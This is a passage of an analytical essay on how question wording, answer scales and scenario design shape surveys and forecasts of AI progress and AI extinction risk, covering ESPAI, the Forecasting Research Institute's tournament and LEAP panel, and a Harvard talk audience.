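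The five misses in the table are also related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, so a forecaster who guessed halfway would be too low on programming, mathematics and revenue at once. Five low answers are therefore not much stronger evidence of a lasting bias than one or two would be.

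Todd describes a second mistake, which has more to do with how people handle numbers. If progress on a benchmark is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will instead expect a rise from 10% to only 12%. The same problem arises with the expert whose "most likely" risk was 0.1% in percentage points and 1% in factors of ten.

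### "Most likely" wording and forecasts that were too slow

Hardly any of these forecasters answered a question about the most likely case. ESPAI's respondents gave years for set probabilities or probabilities for set years. Tournament participants gave percentiles and probabilities. Todd describes his LEAP answers as medians with an interval around them. All three formats are more exact than "most likely", yet people who used each of them still underestimated how fast AI would progress. So "most likely" wording can't be the only reason forecasts were too slow, although it could add to the error where researchers use it.

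Asking for the most likely year might even have made forecasts of dates more accurate, since that year usually comes before the median. Todd notes that "AI 2027", whose dates were modes, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. Even that scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But the people who wrote "AI 2027" also expected faster progress than most people did, so its accuracy doesn't show that modes are better than medians.

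Forecasting scores don't yet show that people who expected rapid progress deserve more trust about the danger. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, with the later group slightly but not significantly ahead. The tournament likewise found no link between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will do everything, and far more widely about what happens afterwards.

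## Survey questions about extinction and other catastrophes

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI also asked researchers, in two formats, how advanced AI would affect humanity. Nearly everyone first divided 100% probability among five kinds of outcome. At the end of the survey, they gave a single probability of extinction or something about as bad. Comparing the two sets of answers is as close as any published result comes to testing how question format affects AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe.

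### Five kinds of outcome

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist at some point. Respondents then gave a probability for each of five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". The example for "extremely good" was rapid growth in human flourishing, and the example for "extremely bad" was human extinction.

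In 2023, 2,704 people gave probabilities for the worst outcome, with a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group, about a third of the whole sample, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the survey had asked only for the most likely outcome, most of them would have appeared simply as optimists.

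The median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. Many people seem to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median doesn't move until enough answers change to shift it to another round number. But the median was 2% in a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers, cited by Grace and colleagues, that used the same five outcomes.

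Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to take part, told Scientific American that not every AI researcher accepts that such machines will be built. The 5% is therefore conditional on the machines being built. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance they will ever exist, and then answers 5%, is giving only a 4% chance of an extremely bad outcome from them. The correction is small unless the respondent thinks the machines are close to impossible. It doesn't apply to the direct questions about extinction, which don't assume the machines will be built.

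### Three direct questions

Each respondent also received one of three direct questions, chosen at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in the time limit.

| Cause | Time limit | People in 2023 | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
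| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about control should have produced lower answers than the general one. Instead, its median was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. But the shares in the last column differ by only four percentage points, which could be chance in samples of this size. The medians differ so much because 47% is just under half and 51% is just over it.

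The 100-year limit should lower the estimate, and it did, but only slightly. Either respondents expect most of the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

Van Erven complained that the survey specified no mechanism for extinction. The question about control names one in outline, and the answers were no lower. This doesn't settle the matter, because naming a cause can itself make an outcome seem more probable.

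The 2022 survey had the same medians for the two questions without a time limit, but only 149 and 162 people answered them. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

On the general question without a time limit, the gap between the 5% median and the 16.2% mean gives a rough measure of the tail of high estimates. At least half of the 1,321 answers were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4%. A handful of very alarmed people couldn't have raised the average that far. If everyone else in the upper half had said 10%, about one respondent in ten would have had to say 100%. A large minority of respondents therefore thinks the risk is several times higher than the median.

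The mean answer to the version with the 100-year limit was 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, reports this figure as "extinction risk", although the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

### The list against the direct question

Grace and colleagues describe the answers in the two formats as close, which is true of the medians but not the means. The worst outcome on the list of five received an average probability of 9%, while answers to the direct questions with known means averaged 16.2% and 14.4%. Both differences in wording should have made the list's average higher, because "extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or similar disempowerment, and only the list required people to assume that the machines exist.

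Someone who has to assign some probability to four other outcomes may lower a high answer. A respondent with no firm view may also lean towards 50% on a yes-or-no question but only towards 20% on a list of five. Some people may have counted a comfortable but powerless humanity as "on balance bad", in which case the two questions measured different things. The order could also matter, because the direct question came last, after respondents had spent some time thinking about the future of AI.

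The published results can't separate these explanations, but they count against the worry that listing the worst outcome beside better ones must inflate estimates of its probability. Among these researchers, the list produced the same median as the general direct question and a much lower mean.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in its "1 in X" experiment, part of a public survey it ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The college graduates who took part came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the Institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it gave examples of rare events and asked for "1 in X".

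The Institute changed two things at once, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percent | 5% | not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Readers argued about the cause in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One thought the scale alone would be a sufficient explanation, reasoning that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while "1 in 1,000" feels high.

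Another expected the examples to matter more and suggested a test. One group would answer in percent after seeing tiny percentages, such as 0.0003% for being killed by lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing ordinary odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. The second group will still give tiny estimates if the odds scale causes them, and the first group will if the examples do. No known study has run this test.

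The examples could work by giving people something to compare extinction with. A respondent who has just read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 has to decide whether extinction is more likely than that. An answer of 1 in 15 million means extinction is fifty times less likely than death by lightning, whereas 5% means it is 15,000 times more likely. Few people answering in percent would think to make that comparison. But deaths by lightning are no evidence about extinction, and respondents may also take a list of very rare events as a sign that the researcher expects a very small number. So the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believe.

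An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a weaker effect could still be large. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. If a change of format lowered the experts' figure by four orders of magnitude instead of six, 3% would become about 1 in 330,000.

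The experts do seem to hold their views firmly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly moved either side towards the other. The experts are therefore less likely to have invented a number on the spot, as many members of the public probably did. But people who resist others' arguments might still give inconsistent answers when the scale changes, and nobody has tested the experts on that.

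### Does 5% mean 5%?

Critics see the public survey as a reason to doubt the AI researchers' 5% as well. Grace replies that someone with a tiny probability in mind would enter 0% or 1%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace also points to the other survey answers. If 5% really means less than 1%, then 10% might mean less than 2%, and it is unclear what 50% would mean. Many respondents gave such high numbers. If only the 5% answers are discounted, the true beliefs would include many values above 10% and hardly any near 5%, which would be strange.

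This is a good reply to the idea that only small answers are wrong. It is weaker if the format compresses the whole scale smoothly, as in Suleymanov's model, where people shift their answers towards equal shares. With the moderate compression used earlier ($\lambda = 0.7$), the answers would translate as follows.

| Answer | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.14% |

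The beliefs in the right-hand column have no strange gap, so Grace's argument can't rule out a threefold exaggeration. But it does make an effect as large as the one in the public survey very hard to believe. A compression strong enough to turn a belief of 1 in 15 million into an answer of 5% would also turn a belief of 1 in 230,000 into an answer of 10%, and nearly half of the researchers answered 10% or more.

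Grace also points out that the effect has appeared only once. If thinking about other rare events reduced people's estimates so drastically, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower estimates, because they would already have come across such comparisons. Their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. This comparison has a selection problem, because people who worry about the risk have more reason to keep thinking about it than people who decide early on that it is negligible. Asking the same people before and after they studied the subject would be a better test.

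Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of advanced AI, the median was also 5%. Enthusiasts for the subject therefore didn't produce the headline figure, though the percentage scale could have influenced both groups equally.

A percentage scale doesn't force everyone to choose between 0% and 1%, because experienced forecasters, at least, will use fractions of a percent. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38%, and experts surveyed in 2026 gave an even smaller figure for a catastrophe in the near future.

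### Does asking promote alarm?

Dietterich's objection that questions about extinction promote the idea of it applies to any survey that names AI as a possible cause. One way around it is to let people name the cause themselves. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey that asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, from most to least probable. About a quarter of them mentioned AI, robots or computers.

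This avoids prompting respondents, but it also doesn't record probabilities. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction will leave it out if they think nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely to do so. The answer leaves out smaller risks, as a "most likely" answer does, though it keeps three outcomes instead of one.

Other surveys ask researchers whether they are concerned or whether they agree with a statement. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A person who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably agree or disagree. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve. False information drew the most concern, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme".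 The answers can't show whether people thought a scenario was likely or only that it would be terrible.

A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, so a headline based on concern can contradict one based on probability even if respondents in both surveys think alike. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not", based on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Grace objects that only 4% of the people that team contacted responded, compared with 15% in her own survey. But the two findings may not conflict, since Grace also says that many AI researchers seem to be more concerned about problems other than extinction.

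Critics also suspect that researchers who were alarmed about AI were more likely to answer. Dietterich declined to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects the survey attracted junior people and those keen to make their views known.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. This evidence refutes the claim that the extinction questions drove people away, but it can't show what the 85% who never started would have said.

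### Forecasts of mass death

Questions about deaths avoid the vagueness of "disempowerment". Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
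|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable to the 5% from Grace and colleagues, because each definition includes outcomes that the other excludes. If a war killed a billion people but humanity recovered, it would meet only the panel's definition, while permanent rule by machines that harmed nobody would meet only the earlier survey's.

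Estimates depend heavily on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction, so a reader who sees only the catastrophe question will underestimate how much the two groups disagree.

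Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as caused by AI. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Those who attributed more of it to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that it's hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the risks that don't come from AI were also large. Two people who foresee the same engineered pandemic can give different answers if only one of them attributes it to the AI that helped design it.

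The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The public gave the lowest estimate here, but its estimate for extinction was higher than the superforecasters' (5% against 1%). These results come from different years and different people, and the extinction question covered every cause, not just AI. But they are consistent with the public distinguishing less sharply than practised forecasters between likely and very unlikely events. If so, the public's low estimate for the smaller disaster is not evidence that it would give a low estimate for extinction.

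An average can also hide how widely the public's answers vary. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. Journalists could give very different impressions of public opinion by accurately reporting only one of these figures.

### Seven bins at a Harvard talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Audience members answered a version of the general question from Grace and colleagues, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which was based on the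 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

About 180 people came to the talk, and 89 completed the survey both before and after it. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, with each range counted at its midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the survey can't show what the public thinks. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and list the added instruction and the ranges among the other reasons the audience's estimates were so much higher than the AI researchers' 5%.

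The ranges were under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Half of the AI researchers' answers would fall in the lowest range or at its upper edge. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 15 million would choose the same range as someone who thinks it is 4%, and the analysis would count both as 2.5%.

The list is also centred on 50%. If people picked ranges at random, the mean would be 50%, the median would be in the 40–60% range, and 57% of answers would be at 40% or higher. The audience's answers before the talk had a mean of 50.5%, the same median range and the same share at 40% or higher.

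After the talk, 61% chose the same range again, far more than the one in seven expected from random choice, so the match doesn't show that people were guessing. But the summary figures would look the same whether the audience was worried or spread itself evenly over the options on the screen. Asking half the audience to write a number would have helped, as would splitting the lowest range into smaller ones.

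The change after the talk is better evidence, because the format was the same both times. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Some of the increase may have come from social pressure after an hour of argument, though the survey was anonymous. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject didn't give significantly higher estimates. This differs slightly from Grace's finding that researchers who have thought more about AI risk tend to give higher estimates, but the audience was small and self-selected.

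### Estimates that nobody asked for in a set format

Many people first saw such probabilities in September 2026, in figures that didn't come from a survey. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, published a post accusing leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and it drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed as readers learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more.

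The estimates cover different periods and conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

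Williams's estimate has a condition similar to the one Kestin and Soares added to their question. To turn his 70% into an overall chance, a reader needs to know how likely he thinks it is that nobody intervenes. If he puts that at 10%, this path adds 7 percentage points to the overall risk; at 60%, it adds 42.

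## The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Like Williams's 70%, LEAP's forecasts of mass death are conditional, here on whether AI progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, but didn't ask how probable each one was.

### Predicting a vote

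In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked each panellist to predict what percentage of voters would choose each of three scenarios in a future vote. In December 2030 the Institute will ask the panel, or a similar group, which scenario best matches AI progress to date. The voters will have no "none of these" option.

| By the end of 2030, AI can do | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | Every job at least as well as any human |
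| Research | Literature reviews, but rarely a workable new answer to a hard problem | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Drafts that need heavy rewriting | Drafts that need ordinary editing | Books that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Housework, with robots | Coffee and dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some human help | The same in any American home, as fast as most people | Many chores in any home in the world, including plumbing repairs |

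The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if the AI costs no more than a human professional would in 2025 and is about as reliable.

On average, experts predicted that 28% of the voters would choose slow and 23% rapid, which leaves about half for moderate. Superforecasters gave rapid an average of 14%, and the public gave it 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts did. A quarter of the experts gave rapid 10% or less, and about a tenth gave it 50% or more.

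An equal split would give each scenario 33%. The experts' averages for slow and rapid are not far below that, but people could arrive at the same numbers by thinking hard about the question, without being influenced by equal shares. If equal shares had a weight of one fifth in the experts' answers, the average for rapid without that influence would be about 20% instead of 23%. If the weight was one half, it would be about 13%. The published results are consistent with either weight and with no influence at all. They also can't show whether moderate came first because experts really expected it or because people tend to settle on a middle scenario.

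### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. Panellists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view. Bouchard also thought that such an ambitious starting point could anchor panellists, making them expect more progress than they otherwise would.

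Household robots are Bouchard's best example. LEAP's slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. On the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users tend to expect fast progress in AI, the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. The comparison is loose because the Metaculus question has requirements that LEAP's scenario lacks.

Connacher Murphy, the lead author of LEAP's white paper, replied in a personal capacity that voters choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario counts as slow, and one with more than the rapid scenario counts as rapid. He said the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities, which other LEAP questions cover better. He also said some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

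The "best match" rule gives everyone a logical answer but makes the answers less informative. The 28% for the slow scenario covers both worlds in which AI hardly improves and worlds in which it does half of all day-long programming jobs. The Institute's descriptions of the scenario also differ. The white paper's summary described it as a plateau near current abilities, while Bouchard read the same text as nearly human-level AI.

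The rule also doesn't address the worry that the descriptions anchor people's expectations. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, argued that panellists couldn't have found the slow scenario very ambitious, because they gave it only 28%. Bouchard replied that if they had given it 95%, someone could have argued that the wording obviously hadn't misled them. Bouchard is right, because one set of answers can't show what people would have said if the lowest scenario had described stagnation. To find out, the Institute would have to give different versions to randomly chosen panellists. Murphy said that LEAP was including tests of framing.

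Bouchard's own forecast was much more pessimistic about AI progress than anything in the survey. In a later comment, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. For programming, that estimate already looks far too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by May 2026 an Anthropic model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The slow scenario requires only about a 50% success rate on eight-hour jobs, and more than four years remain to reach it.

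### Why a share of the vote isn't a probability

A second criticism, which applies however well the Institute chose its scenarios, is that LEAP asked for predicted shares of a vote, but the white paper first reported them as the scenarios' probabilities. Bouchard compared the question to an election forecast. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote may give him a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of winning, and nobody can work out which from the 55%.

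titotal, a pseudonymous forum writer, worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the voters to choose rapid if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because experts can misjudge what they see. LEAP scores such answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

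$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%.$$

Titotal gives the figure as 35%. Either way, her best answer is about 12 points higher than the probability she believes. If LEAP instead scored answers by the size of the error, her best answer would be her median of 20%, the share she expects in the more probable world without rapid progress.

The same formula also works in reverse. If $r$ is the predicted share, $a$ the share expected to choose rapid if progress is rapid, and $b$ the share expected to choose it otherwise, the belief behind the answer is

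$$p = \frac{r - b}{a - b}.$$

The table shows what a panellist who predicted a 23% share for rapid could believe.

| Expected to choose rapid if it happens | Expected to choose rapid if it doesn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

A predicted share equals a probability if the panellist expects every voter to recognize what happened. That expectation might be reasonable for a volcanic eruption (another of Bouchard's examples), but voters who read the same description of slow progress in 2025 disagreed about whether AI had already achieved it.

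Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation. The question, with its scenarios, runs to three and a half pages, and titotal points out that nothing at the end reminds readers what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, later admitted that he had misread it as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The published 23% may therefore be an average of answers to several different questions, and no formula can separate them.

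Ezra Karger of the Institute defended asking experts to predict the vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The Institute couldn't then score a direct forecast of progress, but it can count votes. Karger also argued that an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what other experts will say. Titotal accepts the case for questions that can be scored, but notes that two people can predict a 50% share of the vote for different reasons. One may trust the voters and think rapid progress has an even chance, while the other thinks the voters will choose at random. Titotal would ask for the probability of each scenario directly and then add a question about the vote, so that the Institute could score forecasts and still learn the experts' own views.

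By December 2, 2025, the Institute had corrected the wording in its white paper and its announcement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version in a blog post that month. But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* had already reported the figure as the odds experts gave to rapid progress. Karger says the error doesn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which has other evidence behind it, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate them.

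Confusing votes with probabilities could change the overall estimate of catastrophe risk by up to a factor of two, far less than the effect of changing the answer scale in the Institute's public survey. The median LEAP expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. If we assume for simplicity that the risk is also 2% under moderate progress, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%. The lowest and highest probabilities of rapid progress in the table, 4% and 33%, give overall risks of 2.3% and 4.6%.

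### Rapid progress without a catastrophe

None of the three scenarios mentions a catastrophe. The rapid one has cures for cancer and prize-winning novels but says nothing about whether people keep control of the systems that produce them. An expert who is sure that progress will be rapid and safe would give the same answer as one who is sure that it will be rapid and fatal. (If it were fatal before December 2030, nobody would be left to vote.)

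The Forecasting Research Institute asks about harm separately. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Institute has also used the scenarios to ask about benefits, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts from June and July 2026.

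| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel expects rapid progress to bring both longer lives and a much higher risk of mass death. These forecasts are consistent because the life expectancies are medians. An expert who gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe can still give a median life expectancy of 95, because the median falls among the other 90% of futures. Someone who read only the survey about benefits would see no sign of the danger, even though it used the same scenarios and much the same panel. The share for rapid progress therefore can't replace a direct forecast of catastrophe.

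### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* but asked directly how probable each was. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress.

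That is about ten points more than the 28% that LEAP's experts predicted for the slow scenario. The gap could come from the different wording, the later date or the different mix of respondents, since the LEAP figure covers computer scientists, people in industry and policy researchers as well as economists. Finding out would require a survey that gave both wordings to similar people.

The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-term forecasts. Economists expected much larger changes by 2050 if AI progress was rapid. Annual growth would be 3.5%, and the richest tenth of households would hold 80% of all wealth. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% to 55%, and AI would cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. Each of these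 figures has a historical parallel, such as growth after the Second World War or the participation rate before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

Economists were much less certain about what would happen if progress was rapid than about the overall outlook. This is hard to see in their overall forecasts, which were fairly close together, because an economist who gives rapid progress a small chance can expect extreme or modest effects from it without changing the overall forecast much.

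Karger and colleagues then measured where the disagreement came from. A growth forecast combines the probability of each scenario with the growth expected in it, and economists can differ on either. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects 3% growth under rapid progress and the other expects 10%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%. If they had agreed on 4% growth under rapid progress but given it chances of 10% and 30%, their forecasts would have been 2.2% and 2.6%. In the survey, most of the disagreement about the long run came from differences in the growth expected within each scenario. Experts differed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

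The method may overstate this result. The rapid scenario covers AI with the abilities described and anything more capable. If one economist imagines the minimum and another imagines AI that is superhuman in every field, the analysis would count their disagreement about capabilities as a disagreement about economic effects. Splitting the rapid scenario in two would show how much this matters.

The study covered growth, jobs and wealth, not catastrophe. If experts disagree about catastrophe in the same way, better estimates of how fast AI will progress won't resolve much of that disagreement. The earlier evidence suggests they do, since people who forecast short-run AI progress about equally well still disagreed about extinction. If so, researchers would learn more by asking about the danger within each scenario than by refining the scenario probabilities.

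### The update of June 2026

LEAP's experts raised their expectations of AI slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. In both surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to divide 100% among six levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans.

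| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The table covers only people who answered both times. In the 2026 survey as a whole, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Level 10 would surely include human extinction, but it would also include a golden age, so the 11% isn't an estimate of catastrophe.

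In the same survey, the Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The answer is a real probability, although it still depends on what the panel members will think. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

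A heading in the Institute's announcement gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, assuming a steady rise between the stated dates. Multiplying the medians of different questions is only approximate, but dropping the condition certainly makes AGI look closer than the experts said, by several years on these figures.

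Experts also expected AI to first complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and AI had nearly reached that before the survey closed.

### Mathematics in late 2026

Events have most clearly overtaken the forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the survey between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

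Within a year, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute subject expertise.

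A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. On November 21, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

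A 20% chance by the end of 2030 is about 4% a year if the chance is the same every year. So the median expert gave what happened in the first year a chance of roughly 1 in 25, or lower if the expert thought the chance would grow as AI improved. A 4% forecast isn't wrong just because the event occurred, but a second solution ten weeks after the first makes bad luck a poor explanation. Although the two solutions aren't independent, since both came from the same rapid improvement in AI, they are strong evidence that the median expert underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics.

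LEAP may take longer to score the forecast. LEAP's rules count a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found it. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that nobody would have been likely to produce it without AI. On December 3, 2026, the prizes were still unclaimed. If the institute never issued a report, LEAP would have to record that AI hadn't solved any of the problems, even though two proofs exist.

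The proofs also make the three scenarios harder to apply. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds workable new answers to difficult problems, which is no longer true in mathematics. AI's progress in mathematics is closer to the rapid scenario, but that scenario also requires robots that can repair the plumbing in any home in the world. One panellist predicted this mixture in 2025, with rapid progress in most fields and only moderate progress in robotics. If this mixture lasts until 2030, voters who agree about what AI can do could still choose different scenarios because they give different weights to mathematics and robotics.

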